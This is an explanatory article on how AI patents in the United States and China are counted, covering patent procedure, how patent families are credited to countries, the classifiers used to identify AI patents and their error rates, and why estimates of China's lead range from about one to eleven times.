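# AI patenting in the United States and China and what patent counts can measure

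## What a patent is and how a national count is made

A patent is an exclusive right that a government office grants for a new invention. Patent offices publish what they grant, and economists have long used the totals to compare how much companies and countries invent. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12.1%. Yet American laboratories still release the strongest AI models, and in 2025 they produced 50 notable models to China's 30.

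Both sets of figures can be right, because patents and models are different things. How well the patent figure measures the state of AI depends on what a patent is and on the rules researchers use to count patents.

### What the owner gets

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. Under the U.S. Code's *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*, the owner of an American patent may exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention "throughout the United States", for a term that normally ends 20 years after the filing date. China's Patent Law, as adopted by the National People's Congress (2020), gives owners much the same power inside China. Each right applies only in the country that granted it. There is no "world patent", as *Frequently Asked Questions* from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for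 patents, explains, so a company generally needs a separate patent in each country or region where it wants protection. It also has to watch for infringers and take them to court itself.

A patent does not entitle its owner to use the invention. In WIPO's example, a laptop can contain hundreds of inventions, and a company that has patented one of them may still need licences for the others.

In return for the right, the applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. *Patents and Artificial Intelligence* (Thomas and Murdick, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presents the patent system as an exchange in which the inventor gets a temporary monopoly for sharing this knowledge with everyone else. The disclosure also makes patents countable, whereas a company that keeps its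 method secret leaves no record for a researcher to find.

Before granting a patent, an examiner checks that the invention is new, not obvious to a specialist, and of some practical use. The last test is easy to pass. Chinese law requires only that someone can make or use the invention and that it "can produce positive results". The examiner does not measure whether a speech-recognition method makes fewer errors than a rival product, or whether anybody would buy it. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, called patents "an output, not an outcome" in Axios' *Patent applications from Chinese inventors pass U.S. for first time*. Most patents cover improvements to existing inventions, WIPO notes. An owner is free to leave a patent unused, and a court can later revoke it.

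### One invention, from filing to citation

Suppose a firm in Beijing develops a method for recognising speech in a noisy car. Three of the four engineers who develop it live in Beijing, and the fourth lives in California. This example uses an imaginary firm and dates to illustrate the real patenting procedure.

On 10 March 2020 the firm files a patent application with China's patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA). The application contains a description of the method and a set of claims, which define what the firm wants to protect. Because the engineers made the invention as part of their jobs, Chinese law gives their employer the right to apply for the patent. The application lists the engineers as inventors, and the firm will be the owner, which patent databases call the assignee.

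The firm is applying for an invention patent, China's examined patent and the counterpart of a US utility patent. China also offers a cheaper right called a utility model, which lasts 10 years instead of 20 and which CNIPA grants after only a preliminary check. A utility model would not cover the firm's invention, because the law limits utility models to the shape or structure of a product. A new microphone housing might qualify, but a method of processing speech does not. Utility models outnumber invention patents in China across all technologies, but Thomas and Murdick put them at only around 3% of the Chinese total in AI, so leaving them out of an AI count, as most researchers do, changes it little.

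The application stays confidential for the next 18 months, until CNIPA publishes it in September 2021. By then CNIPA has checked the paperwork but not necessarily the invention. After publication, the firm may ask users of the method for royalties, but it cannot yet stop them from using it. A count of published applications includes this one from then on, whether or not CNIPA later grants a patent.

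The delay matters because AI changes quickly. An application filed in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would normally have become public in May 2024. A count made in December 2026 will include few applications filed after June 2025. Applicants who seek protection only in the United States can also ask the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) not to publish their applications, so counts of US applications are somewhat low.

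In China the applicant has to request examination within three years of filing, or CNIPA treats the application as withdrawn. The Beijing firm requests it at once. The examiner objects that the claims overlap with earlier work, the firm narrows them, and on 15 June 2022 CNIPA announces the grant, its decision to issue the patent. A firm with an identical invention that took longer to request examination might have waited until 2024 or later for its grant. Thomas and Murdick wrote in 2020 that the time from application to grant in China ranged from less than two years to more than four, depending mostly on when the applicant requested examination. A jump in one year's grants can therefore come from applications filed over several earlier years.

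The Chinese patent gives no protection in the United States, so the firm also applies there. Chinese law requires a confidentiality check before anyone files abroad for an invention made in China, so the firm first submits the invention to CNIPA. It then files with the USPTO on 1 February 2021, within the twelve months that international patent agreements allow for claiming "priority". With priority, the American examiner judges whether the method was new as of March 2020, the date of the Chinese filing. The 18 months before publication also run from that date, so the American application becomes public at about the same time as the Chinese one. The USPTO examines applications without a separate request and grants this one in May 2023. The 20-year term, however, starts from the American filing date. If the firm keeps paying its fees, its Chinese patent will expire in March 2040 and its American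 patent in February 2041.

The two sets of documents now make up a patent family, which is all the filings, in any country, that protect the same invention. It is also an international patent family because offices in two jurisdictions have published the documents. Many researchers prefer to count international families. They reason that a company pays for a second filing only when it expects the invention to be worth something abroad.

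In 2025 a carmaker in Michigan obtains a US patent on voice controls that lists the Beijing firm's American patent as earlier work. For the Beijing firm this is a forward citation, a reference from a later patent. It adds to the citation totals that analysts use as a rough sign of influence, but not to any count of patents. The citation may be credited to either country. A dataset that sorts patents by granting office records it as one US patent citing another, while an analyst who works with families and assigns this one to China records it as an American patent citing a Chinese invention.

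### Which country gets the patent

The firm has one invention, two applications and two grants. To turn these into a national total, a researcher has to decide what to count, which country to credit and which year to use. Researchers have no agreed answer to any of these questions.

*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts utility patents granted by the USPTO and invention patents granted by CNIPA separately, so the Beijing firm's method is counted once in each total. Most other compilers count patent families, which removes the duplicate but requires them to assign each family to one country. Stanford HAI uses the country whose office published the earliest grant. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026), which is built on CSET's data, uses the country where the inventor first filed. This series counts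 a family as an application only while all its documents are pending, and as a granted patent once any office has approved one, so its "applications" do not include every request for a patent.

Two other approaches assign patents to countries by inventor or by owner rather than by patent office. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US federal agency, uses the inventors' locations. Its *Priority patent families granted in artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy, and related advances* (2026) takes these locations from the first filing and dates each family by its first grant. Its *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy* (2026) counts only international families and divides each one among countries in proportion to where the inventors live. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of Europe's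 place in AI patenting, uses the owner's location. It sorts the AI Index's patents once by the applicant's country and once by the country of the applicant's parent company.

The same speech-recognition method comes out as follows.

| Count | Credited to China | Credited to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 1 (granted 2022) | 1 (granted 2023) |
| Stanford HAI | 1 (2022) | 0 |
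| Our World in Data | 1 (an application until June 2022, a granted patent afterwards) | 0 |
| NCSES, international families | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| *Owning the Intelligence*, by applicant or parent | 1 | 0 |

Small changes in the facts would change these counts. If CNIPA had not decided until 2024, the US grant of May 2023 would have been the earliest, and Stanford HAI's rule would have assigned the whole family to the United States. If a US company bought a controlling stake in the firm, the count by parent company would credit the United States, even if the engineers kept working in the same place. If the firm had never filed abroad, the international count would leave it out, but its place in the Chinese count would not change.

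The 74.2% at the head of the comparison is the share of AI inventions whose earliest grant came from the Chinese patent office, not the share that Chinese companies own or Chinese engineers devised. For China the difference is probably modest, because few of the applicants at its patent office are foreign. By Thomas and Murdick's figures, domestic applicants filed almost 90% of CNIPA's invention patent applications in all technologies in 2019, compared with 48% at the USPTO. A count of each office's grants is therefore likely to credit the United States with a lot of foreign invention, and China with much less. Sorting by owner would deal with this directly, but the records are incomplete. *Owning the Intelligence* found no information on the applicant for around 17% of AI patents.

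Patent grants also lag behind the inventions they protect. The newest grants in Stanford HAI's 2026 report are from 2024, and because examination takes time, many of them protect inventions from the early 2020s. The contrasting count of notable models covers those released in 2025.

### What people infer from the totals

Commentators read national patent counts as evidence of a technological lead, a commercial advantage, and a strategic contest between states. Axios combined all three when it called patent data a key indicator of "science and technology prowess" and of the economic and national security strength that accompanies it. The first conclusion assumes that a patent represents about the same amount of new technology in both countries. The second assumes that patents bring in money or keep competitors out of a market. Stanford HAI suggests this commercial reading when it says that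 patents offer insight into "applied innovation and commercial development". Fang and colleagues adopt the strategic reading when they present their work as a better way to measure a rivalry between two dominant powers. That reading makes most sense if governments direct the patenting or gain some leverage from it. Any of these conclusions can be true without the others. A company may earn a great deal from a patent on a modest improvement, and a government may want patents for reasons that have little to do with sales or technical merit.

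## How software decides which patents concern AI

Neither the USPTO nor CNIPA has an official category for AI, as Fang and colleagues point out, so researchers have to identify AI patents before they can count them. Patent offices give every patent one or more codes for its technical field, taken from the International Patent Classification (IPC) or the more detailed Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), but AI inventions appear in many different fields. A patent on a hospital scanner that uses a neural network, for example, may carry only the codes for medical imaging.

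Fang and colleagues' data contain about 7.7 million US patents and 5.4 million Chinese ones, too many for anyone to read, so researchers use software to sort them. The number of AI patents they find depends heavily on the sorting rule they choose.

### Four ways to find an AI patent

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, applied each of four methods for identifying AI patents to all patents the USPTO granted from 1990 to 2019.

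| Method | Rule | Patents found |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | An AI term appears anywhere in the patent's text | 67,187 |
| Classification codes with keywords (WIPO's method) | The patent has certain codes, certain terms, or a combination of the two | 158,652 |
| Citations to research | The patent cites at least one scientific paper on AI | 178,004 |
| Trained classifier (the USPTO's method) | Software trained on examples gives the patent at least a 50% probability of being AI | 595,047 |

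Keyword search is the easiest method to run. The list in this comparison includes terms such as "machine learning", "neural networks" and "pattern recognition". The search misses inventions that a patent describes in other words. The Beijing firm's patent on speech recognition in a noisy car might describe estimating a sequence of words from an acoustic signal without mentioning a neural network. Lists also go out of date. *DeepInnovation AI* (Gong, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "diffusion models", a technique behind many image generators, which no list could include before researchers coined the term. A search also ignores context, so it can produce false hits, such as a patent on a water pump that mentions machine learning once, as something a user could add.

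Classification codes help with the problem of wording, because the patent office assigns them regardless of the terms an applicant uses. Few researchers rely on codes alone. WIPO's 2019 method combines them with terms that appear in the title, abstract or claims. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) took its codes and phrases from WIPO but searched for the phrases only in titles. Its data went back to 1976, yet it found only about 132,000 US patents, fewer than Hötte and colleagues found with WIPO's method.

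The CSET data behind the Our World in Data series also come from codes and keywords. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, expect such rules to flag few patents wrongly but miss many, and so understate the total. They also found that searches that worked in 2019 had to change a few years later, because patent offices retire old codes and create new ones. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) offers a version of the method that researchers can update easily as new AI techniques appear.

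Software can link a patent to AI through citations to the research it builds on. However, only about a third of US patents granted in 2019 cite any scientific work, and this method cannot find AI patents among the rest. It can also pick up patents that cite an AI paper only for a minor point.

Researchers train a classifier by giving it examples of patents that concern AI and patents that do not, and it learns which patterns of words separate them. It needs no fixed rule and can find an AI patent that uses none of the expected terms. But its mistakes are harder to trace than a fixed rule's, and its accuracy depends on the quality of the examples.

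The four methods together flagged 735,565 different patents, but all four agreed on only 10,859. Hötte and colleagues put that share at 1.36%, although their own totals give about 1.5%. For any two methods, the patents that both flagged made up roughly 20% or less of the patents that either flagged. Differences in the sizes of the sets explain part of this low overlap. The USPTO's set is so much larger than the keyword set that the two would have overlapped by only 11% even if the USPTO's classifier had flagged every keyword patent. But the other three methods also flagged about 140,000 patents that the USPTO's classifier left out.

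The methods also gave different trends. The citation method and the USPTO's classifier show growth slowing in the last years of the data, while keywords and WIPO's method show it accelerating. Depending on the method, 3% to 17% of all US patents granted in 2019 concerned AI. Hötte and colleagues did not try to say which method was best, since AI has no clear definition to judge by. To measure a method's mistakes, researchers need a set of patents that people have read and labelled.

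### Measuring the mistakes

With such a set, researchers usually report three scores:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

TP (true positives) is the number of AI patents that the software flags, FP (false positives) is the number of non-AI patents it flags, and FN (false negatives) is the number of AI patents it misses. Precision is the share of flagged patents that concern AI, and recall is the share of AI patents that the software flags. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

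The USPTO tested its original classifier on 368 documents that patent examiners had labelled by hand. The published scores imply that 40 of these documents concerned AI. The classifier flagged 37 documents, 15 of them correctly, for a precision of 40.5% (15/37). It missed 25 of the 40 AI documents, for a recall of 37.5% (15/40). Its F1 score was 39%. With so few AI documents in the sample, chance could easily have moved the precision or recall by ten points.

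The classifier also labelled 87% of the documents correctly, but this is little evidence that it can identify AI patents. Because 328 of the 368 documents did not concern AI, software that never flagged anything would have been right 89% of the time.

For someone who only wants a total, this poor classifier did surprisingly well. It flagged 37 documents when the true number was 40. Pairolero and colleagues explain why with a simple equation:

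flagged patents × precision = true AI patents × recall

The number of patents the software flags, multiplied by its precision, equals the actual number of AI patents multiplied by its recall, because both products are the number of AI patents correctly found. If precision and recall are equal, there are as many false positives as missed patents, so the total is correct even if most of the flagged patents do not concern AI. The errors do not cancel in the same way when a researcher studies which companies own AI patents or how often other inventors cite them.

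### The USPTO's dataset

The USPTO used its classifier to build the Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD), released in 2021, which covered 13.2 million US patents and published applications. The classifier used a separate model for each of eight technologies: machine learning, natural language processing, speech, computer vision, knowledge processing, planning and control, AI hardware, and evolutionary computation, which searches for solutions by methods modelled on natural selection. A document counts as AI if any of the models flags it.

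This broad definition includes techniques much older than today's large language models. Fang and colleagues, who use the same categories, illustrate planning and control with a patent on a processor's cooling system. The system uses rules of "fuzzy" logic, which allows for degrees of truth, to balance a fan against a cooling device. Many readers would not think of that as AI, although fuzzy logic has long been part of the field.

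The USPTO's researchers chose most of their training examples by classification codes, citations and family links rather than by reading the patents. The positive examples, or "seeds", were documents that four classification systems all placed in the relevant technology. They sampled the negative examples, or "anti-seeds", at random from documents that had no close citation or family link to the seeds and generally had different codes. Examiners checked a sample of these labels and found about 92% correct. But most of the examples were clearly AI or clearly something else, and the training set contained very few borderline cases.

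Borderline cases are hard for people too. On documents from outside the training examples, USPTO examiners scored 34.8% for precision and 81.6% for recall, an F1 score of about 49%. The original classifier's 39% was low, but not far below the examiners' score. These cases are difficult partly because many patents describe software that receives data and uses it to control something, and it is often unclear when such software counts as AI.

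In the 2023 update, Pairolero and colleagues extended the dataset to 15.4 million documents and tried to fill this gap. The original method represented each word by one fixed set of numbers. They replaced it with BERT for Patents, a language model that represents a word differently depending on the words around it. They also added harder training examples through active learning, an established technique that Islam Erana and Finlayson (2024) also applied to AI patents in *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime*. In active learning, the software selects the documents whose predicted probability of concerning AI is closest to 50%, people label them, and the software trains again on the new labels. For the update, graduate students in AI labelled 1,147 documents this way.

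The original and updated models disagreed on 55% of the documents that at least one of them flagged as AI. Pairolero and colleagues checked 30 of these disputed documents, all from 2019. On this sample, the updated model had a precision of 68.2% and a recall of 78.9%, compared with 50% and 21.1% for the original.

So the update is better than the original, and Fang and colleagues' comparison with 40.5% and 37.5% does not apply to it. Its performance on ordinary patents is harder to judge, because the 30 documents show only which version is more often right when the two disagree. In a separate check, three reviewers each read a different batch of 100 documents that only the updated model had flagged. They judged 39% of the 300 to be AI, with individual reviewers' figures ranging from 20% to 59%. The updated model flags about 50% more documents a year than the original did, and Pairolero and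 colleagues warn that its standard setting probably overstates the total. To balance precision and recall, they suggest counting a document only if its probability of being AI is at least about 86%, instead of 50%. They could not repeat the original test because they had used the 368 hand-labelled documents to train the new model.

### The FGYZ classifier

Fang and colleagues built their classifier, FGYZ (named after their initials), from the same seeds and anti-seeds. They took PatentSBERTa, a language model that other researchers had trained on patent text, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on these examples. The model turns a patent's abstract and claims into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. A small additional network converts the list into a probability that the patent belongs to a given technology.

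Each of the USPTO's eight technologies has its own classifier, and a patent can belong to more than one technology. Fang and colleagues dropped evolutionary computation from their analysis because it had too few examples to learn from. Its test set contained six AI patents, and the classifier found none of them. A patent counts as AI if any of the other seven classifiers flags it.

For each technology, Fang and colleagues trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the other 20%. The published scores imply that, across all eight test sets, the classifiers flagged 463 examples, 449 of them correctly, and missed 43 that they should have flagged. These counts give the headline figures of 97.0% precision, 91.3% recall and an F1 score of 94.0%.

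Fang and colleagues present these figures next to the USPTO classifier's 40.5% and 37.5%, and others have repeated the contrast. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, states that the US government's "official" classifier finds fewer than four in ten true AI patents. This is true only of the original model, as Fang and colleagues make clear in their June 2026 summary.

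A bigger problem with the comparison is that the two classifiers were tested on different kinds of documents. FGYZ's test examples were seeds and anti-seeds, so they were mostly clear cases. The USPTO's 368 documents came from outside both groups, where the difficult cases are. Fang and colleagues describe their examples as manually labelled, but according to Pairolero and colleagues, database searches and automatic sampling produced them, and examiners checked only a sample. If about 8% of the labels are wrong, a score of 97% partly measures how well FGYZ reproduces the results of the original searches, including their mistakes. Fang and colleagues do not report how FGYZ performs on the 368 documents, which would have been the most direct comparison.

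The closest match is with the updated AIPD model. The USPTO's researchers published scores for it from five rounds of training on 80% of their examples and testing on the rest, although Fang and colleagues write that the researchers reported no test scores.

| Technology | Updated AIPD: precision / recall | FGYZ: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 83.1% / 93.5% | 100% / 95.8% |
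| Natural language processing | 90.6% / 96.5% | 100% / 94.0% |
| Speech | 79.6% / 94.2% | 97.6% / 100% |
| Computer vision | 72.5% / 88.8% | 91.1% / 100% |
| Knowledge processing | 56.8% / 84.3% | 97.5% / 95.1% |
| Planning and control | 62.8% / 80.2% | 97.4% / 94.9% |
| AI hardware | 78.6% / 85.6% | 96.3% / 83.9% |

FGYZ still has higher precision in every row, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline comparison, and the updated model has slightly better recall in language processing and hardware. Even in this comparison, the USPTO's test was harder because it included the borderline documents and, for machine learning, had about 14 negative examples for every positive one, compared with four in FGYZ's test. More negatives per positive create more chances for false positives, which lowers precision even if the classifier is equally good.

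Fang and colleagues also looked at the patents on which FGYZ and the AIPD disagree. They took the patents that both flag as the most reliable examples of AI, then asked which of the disputed patents have more in common with them. One test used citations. For two groups of patents, A and B, they calculated

R(A→B) = (share of A's citations to patents outside A that go to B) / (B's share of all patents outside A)

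and averaged the result with the same calculation in the other direction. A value of 1 means that the groups cite each other about as often as they would by chance. In every technology, patents that only FGYZ flagged had stronger citation links to the reliable group than patents that only the AIPD flagged. A second test compared vocabulary, giving less weight to words that are common in non-AI patents. FGYZ's patents were closer to the reliable group in every technology except language processing.

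The citation result is more persuasive because FGYZ does not use citations to classify patents. It does use their text, so the patents it classifies as AI are likely to share vocabulary with known AI patents whether or not the classification is correct. Together, the tests are decent evidence that FGYZ improves on the AIPD, but they do not show how often it misclassifies patents.

In *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, Wu, Min and colleagues, like FGYZ, found serious weaknesses in the widely used methods. After they cleaned up the training labels, their models substantially outperformed the existing approaches, including the USPTO's.

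### From test scores to a national count

Precision depends on how common AI patents are in the data, so a precision of 97% in tests does not mean that only 3% of the patents in a national count are there by mistake. In FGYZ's tests, one example in five was positive. Each individual technology is usually rarer than that among real patents, so there are more non-AI patents for each classifier to flag wrongly.

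The false-positive rate is more useful here. It is the share of non-AI patents that a classifier flags, and it does not depend on how common AI is. Fang and colleagues' test results imply these rates for the seven classifiers:

| Classifier | Negative test examples | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 203 | 5 | 2.5% |
| AI hardware | 621 | 5 | 0.8% |
| Planning and control | 313 | 2 | 0.6% |
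| Speech | 161 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Knowledge processing | 165 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Machine learning | 285 | 0 | 0% |
| Natural language processing | 199 | 0 | 0% |

A patent enters the AI count if any of the seven classifiers flags it. Their false-positive rates sum to about 5.1%, so about 5.1% of non-AI patents would be counted by mistake if no two classifiers wrongly flagged the same patent. Some overlap is likely, which makes 5.1% an upper bound, provided that real patents resemble the test examples.

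In 2023 CNIPA granted 895,488 invention patents, and FGYZ flagged 183,302 of them as AI, leaving about 712,000. If roughly that many patents truly have nothing to do with AI, up to 5.1% of that number, or about 37,000, could be in the Chinese AI count by mistake. These would make up a fifth of the count, so its precision would be about 80% instead of 97%.

Assuming that real patents resemble the test examples is generous to the classifier. The USPTO's researchers chose the anti-seeds because they were far from AI, whereas CNIPA's grants include many ordinary control systems and image sensors, which are much easier to confuse with AI. The error rates are also based on only 14 mistakes, and a classifier that makes no errors on 285 examples could still have a true error rate of around 1%. The real number of false positives could therefore be above 37,000, but FGYZ also misses some AI patents,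 which would offset part of the excess.

The same calculation for the United States gives about 9,200 possible false positives among 48,197 flagged patents, or 19%. Because the two countries' proportions are so similar, removing these patents from both counts would hardly change the ratio between them. The comparison depends mostly on whether the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on Chinese patents as on American ones.

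### Does it work on Chinese patents?

FGYZ was trained only on American examples. Fang and colleagues could apply it to Chinese patents because their Chinese records include standardised English versions of the abstracts and claims. They checked the results in three ways.

FGYZ first looked at the probabilities for Chinese patents, most of which were close to either 0% or 100% in every technology except evolutionary computation. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because classifiers often give extreme probabilities when they are wrong. Pairolero and colleagues compared the two versions of the AIPD on machine learning and found that in 42% of the disagreements, one version gave a probability of at least 90% and the other no more than 10%.

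The citation check is better. Using the same measure as before, Fang and colleagues found that the Chinese patents FGYZ flagged had much stronger links to American AI patents than other Chinese patents did, and weaker links to American patents outside AI. This held in every technology. In language processing, machine learning and speech, the links to American AI patents were several times as strong. In the vocabulary check, the flagged patents were also closer in wording to American AI patents than other Chinese patents were.

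These results make it very unlikely that FGYZ fails badly on Chinese patents. But they come from comparing averages for large groups, and an average can hide many errors. If a fifth of the flagged patents were not about AI, the other four-fifths would probably still give the group strong links to American AI. The vocabulary check could also miss errors caused by wording. If Chinese applicants tended to add AI terms to patents on ordinary software, FGYZ would flag more of those patents, and the same terms would make them look more like American AI patents in the check.

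Fang and colleagues report no test on hand-labelled Chinese patents, so there is no precision or recall figure for China. The 97.0% and 91.3% apply only to American examples. Specialists could produce a first estimate by reading a few hundred randomly chosen Chinese patents, though the wide range among the USPTO's reviewers suggests that they would first need to agree on a definition of AI.

Large language models could do the labelling more cheaply. Gong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 label patents from around the world, then used those labels to train the classifier behind a dataset of 2.4 million AI patents. *Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which three different models label each patent and the majority decides. The paper still does not present this as a replacement for human labels, because different models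 can make the same mistakes.

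## How large China's lead is under each way of counting

Fang and colleagues find that China granted 3.8 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2023, but that the two countries granted almost the same number in total from 2010 to 2023. The ratio is 6.2 in Stanford HAI's figures for 2024 and about 11 in the US government's figures. Most of the variation in these results comes from differences in what researchers count.

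### The main counts

The US government's figures come from the National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026), which NCSES prepared. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) covers only generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and includes inventions for which no office has yet granted a patent. IFI CLAIMS, a company that sells patent data, published worldwide totals in *Inventing AI* (2026) and in a press release, *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026).

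| Source | What it counts | Year | Country credited | World | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Granted families | 2024 | Office of earliest grant | 131,121 | 97,990 | 15,920 | 6.2 |
| National Science Board | Granted families | 2024 | Inventors' location | 110,000 | about 82,500 | 7,600 | 10.9 |
| Fang and colleagues | Single granted patents | 2023 | Granting office | – | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
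| Fang and colleagues | Single granted patents | 2010–2023 | Granting office | – | 651,629 | 659,504 | 0.99 |
| WIPO, generative AI only | Published families | 2025 | Inventors' location | 37,808 | 24,000–30,000 (estimate) | 4,380 | 5.5–6.8 |
| IFI CLAIMS | Grants | 2025 | – | 107,279 | – | – | – |

Stanford HAI's text gives the US figure as 15,290, but its chart gives 15,920. The chart is almost certainly right, because its regional figures add up to about 132,000, and 15,920 is 12.1% of that, the share Stanford HAI reports. The National Science Board gives China's share (75%) rather than a count, so the 82,500 in the table is three-quarters of the world total.

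The least reliable number in the table is Fang and colleagues' US figure for 2023, because their US data for that year are probably incomplete. They contain only 227,499 US patents of all kinds, whereas the National Science Board reports 326,000 for 2024. A sharp dip in US patents in 2023 is unlikely, because American owners received more that year (159,000) than in 2024 (152,000). Part of the decline that Fang and colleagues describe since 2020 is real, since grants to American owners fell by 11% between 2019 and 2023, but that fall is far too small to explain a total of 227,499.

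Fang and colleagues have incomplete data on US patents for 2023, and they classify 21.2% of the patents they have as AI. If the same share held for a full year of about 326,000 grants, the United States would have granted roughly 69,000 AI patents, and China's lead would be 2.7 to one. Stanford SCCEI's claim that China issues "nearly four times" as many AI patents relies on the same incomplete data, so it probably overstates the lead.

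### Applications, patents and families

IFI CLAIMS counted 209,518 AI patent applications and 107,279 grants worldwide in 2025. Examination takes years and AI filings have been growing quickly, so most of the 2025 grants came from earlier years with fewer applications. The ratio of grants to applications therefore can't be read as a success rate of about half.

Tech Monitor's *AI patent activity* reports that China had 70% of AI patent publications in the year to May 2026. It argues that this share overstates China's commercial position by a factor of about two, because China has a low ratio of grants to applications. But the ratio cannot be a success rate, because Taiwan and South Korea have ratios above 1.0 in the same data, and no office can approve more applications than it receives over the long run. A country whose filings are rising fast will have a low ratio even if its examiners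 eventually approve most of them.

Counting families instead of single patents lowers the US total by more than a third. The National Science Board reports that American inventors received 12,000 AI patents from the USPTO in 2024 but credits them with only 7,600 AI families. Roberge (2026) explains the methods behind these figures in *Patent and Trademark Indicators for the Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* and notes that an invention covered by one patent in some countries may need several in another. The Board also counts a family only once, in the year of its first grant, while any later US patent on the same invention adds to the USPTO total. Using 12,000 as the US figure would reduce China's lead from 11 to one to about seven to one, but that comparison would be unfair to China because it would still count Chinese inventions only once.

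Many US inventors first file a provisional application, a cheap way to secure an early filing date before they submit a full one. International databases contain almost nothing about these provisional filings, not even the inventors' names or the technology codes. A researcher who used only first filings would have to leave out about 3 million of the 35 million families in the database, a disproportionate number of them American. Roberge used the first full application in each family instead, so missing data on provisional applications does not explain the National Science Board's low US figure.

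### Broad and narrow definitions of AI

WIPO reports more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025, over twice the number of applications IFI CLAIMS counted. Counting families should give a lower total, because a single family can contain several applications. IFI CLAIMS also supplied some of WIPO's data, so the gap must come mostly from how the two organisations define AI. For generative AI, IFI CLAIMS has the higher count, with about 48,000 applications (23% of its AI total) compared with WIPO's 37,808 families.

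Fang and colleagues also define AI broadly. They count about 231,000 AI patents at just two offices in 2023, whereas Stanford HAI counts about 121,000 worldwide for that year. Some of the difference arises because Stanford HAI counts patent families, but much of it comes from the USPTO's wide categories. Planning and control, which includes many industrial control systems, covers about 14% of all patents in each country by Fang and colleagues' classification. Overall, they label about a fifth of US patents as AI. The National Science Board's figures suggest a share closer to 8%, based on 12,000 AI patents by American inventors and 152,000 patents of all kinds that went to American owners.

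Fang and colleagues find a similar mix of AI technologies in both countries, so a broader definition should raise both totals by similar proportions. The gap between their ratio and Stanford HAI's probably has more to do with how each treats patent families. When a Japanese firm patents an invention first in Japan and then in the United States, Fang and colleagues add one to the US total and Stanford HAI does not. Stanford HAI also counts an American invention only once, even if it has several US patents.

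### Where the patent was granted and where the inventor lives

Fang and colleagues count patents by the office that granted them rather than by the owner's nationality. A US patent owned by Canon of Japan or Samsung of South Korea adds to the American total, and a patent that CNIPA grants to Microsoft adds to the Chinese one. The effect is much larger for the United States, where only 47% of the patents granted in 2024 went to American owners. Samsung filed the most US AI patent applications in 2025, with 682, just ahead of Google with 671, according to IFI CLAIMS.

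Stanford HAI and the National Science Board both count patent families from the same European database and report grants for 2024, but Stanford HAI credits the office of the earliest grant and the Board credits the inventors' location. The Board's world total is 16% lower, probably because it defines AI differently. Its figure for China is also 16% lower, but its figure for the United States is 52% lower. Its figure for Japan is higher, at almost 5,800 compared with about 5,300 by Stanford HAI's rule (estimated from Stanford HAI's per-person figure). These differences are what one would expect if a large part of the United States total in an office count consisted of inventions made in other countries.

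India is a more extreme example. Stanford HAI credits it with about 530 AI patents in 2024, while NCSES credits Indian inventors with 954. Many of these inventions presumably received their first patent elsewhere, so counting by patent office places them under another country.

Inventor counts are also imperfect, because some patent offices supply incomplete records. When a document does not say where the inventors live, Roberge looks for this in other documents from the same patent family. If none of them has it, he assumes the inventors live in the owner's country, and if that is also missing, he uses the country of the patent office. The last assumption will usually be right for China, because foreigners file few of the applications there. The assumption about owners is riskier, because it would credit an invention from Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, for example, to the United States.

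Any single figure for China's lead is somewhat artificial because a multinational may have its headquarters in one country, its engineers in several others and its patents in many. *Owning the Intelligence* finds that multinationals hold most granted AI patents, although domestic firms outnumber them among applicants.

Inventor counts are more useful for finding out where research takes place, while office counts are more useful for finding out how crowded a market is with patents, because Samsung's US patents restrict competitors in the United States just as much as Google's do. Readers can easily mistake an office count for a measure of national inventiveness when a chart labels its lines "China" and "United States". In Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patents submitted* (2026), for example, those labels refer to where the applicant filed.

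### Yearly grants and accumulated totals

The two countries can be nearly equal over 14 years despite a ratio of 3.8 in one year because China's growth came late. By Fang and colleagues' count, AI made up 3% of Chinese patents and 15% of American ones in 2014. China passed the United States in annual AI grants only around 2020.

Counts by inventor show the same late rise. Axios, citing an earlier NCSES study, reported that inventors in China received 650 AI patents in 2012 and Americans about 920. By 2022 the annual count was more than 40,000 for China and about 9,400 for the United States. The National Science Board gives a US figure of 7,600 for 2024, but the fall may not be real, because the Board revised its list of technologies between the two editions. US growth does seem to have stopped, though. IFI CLAIMS, using its own definition, finds that AI grants in the United States were about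 7% lower in 2025 than in 2023.

At the end of 2023, the United States led in the accumulated total by only 7,875 patents, while China was granting about 135,000 more a year than the United States. At that rate, China would have taken the lead before the end of January 2024, or a few months later if the US data for 2023 are incomplete. Fang and colleagues also count 217,000 American AI patents from 1976 to 2009, a period their Chinese data do not cover. Even with these included, China would probably have caught up by about the end of 2025.

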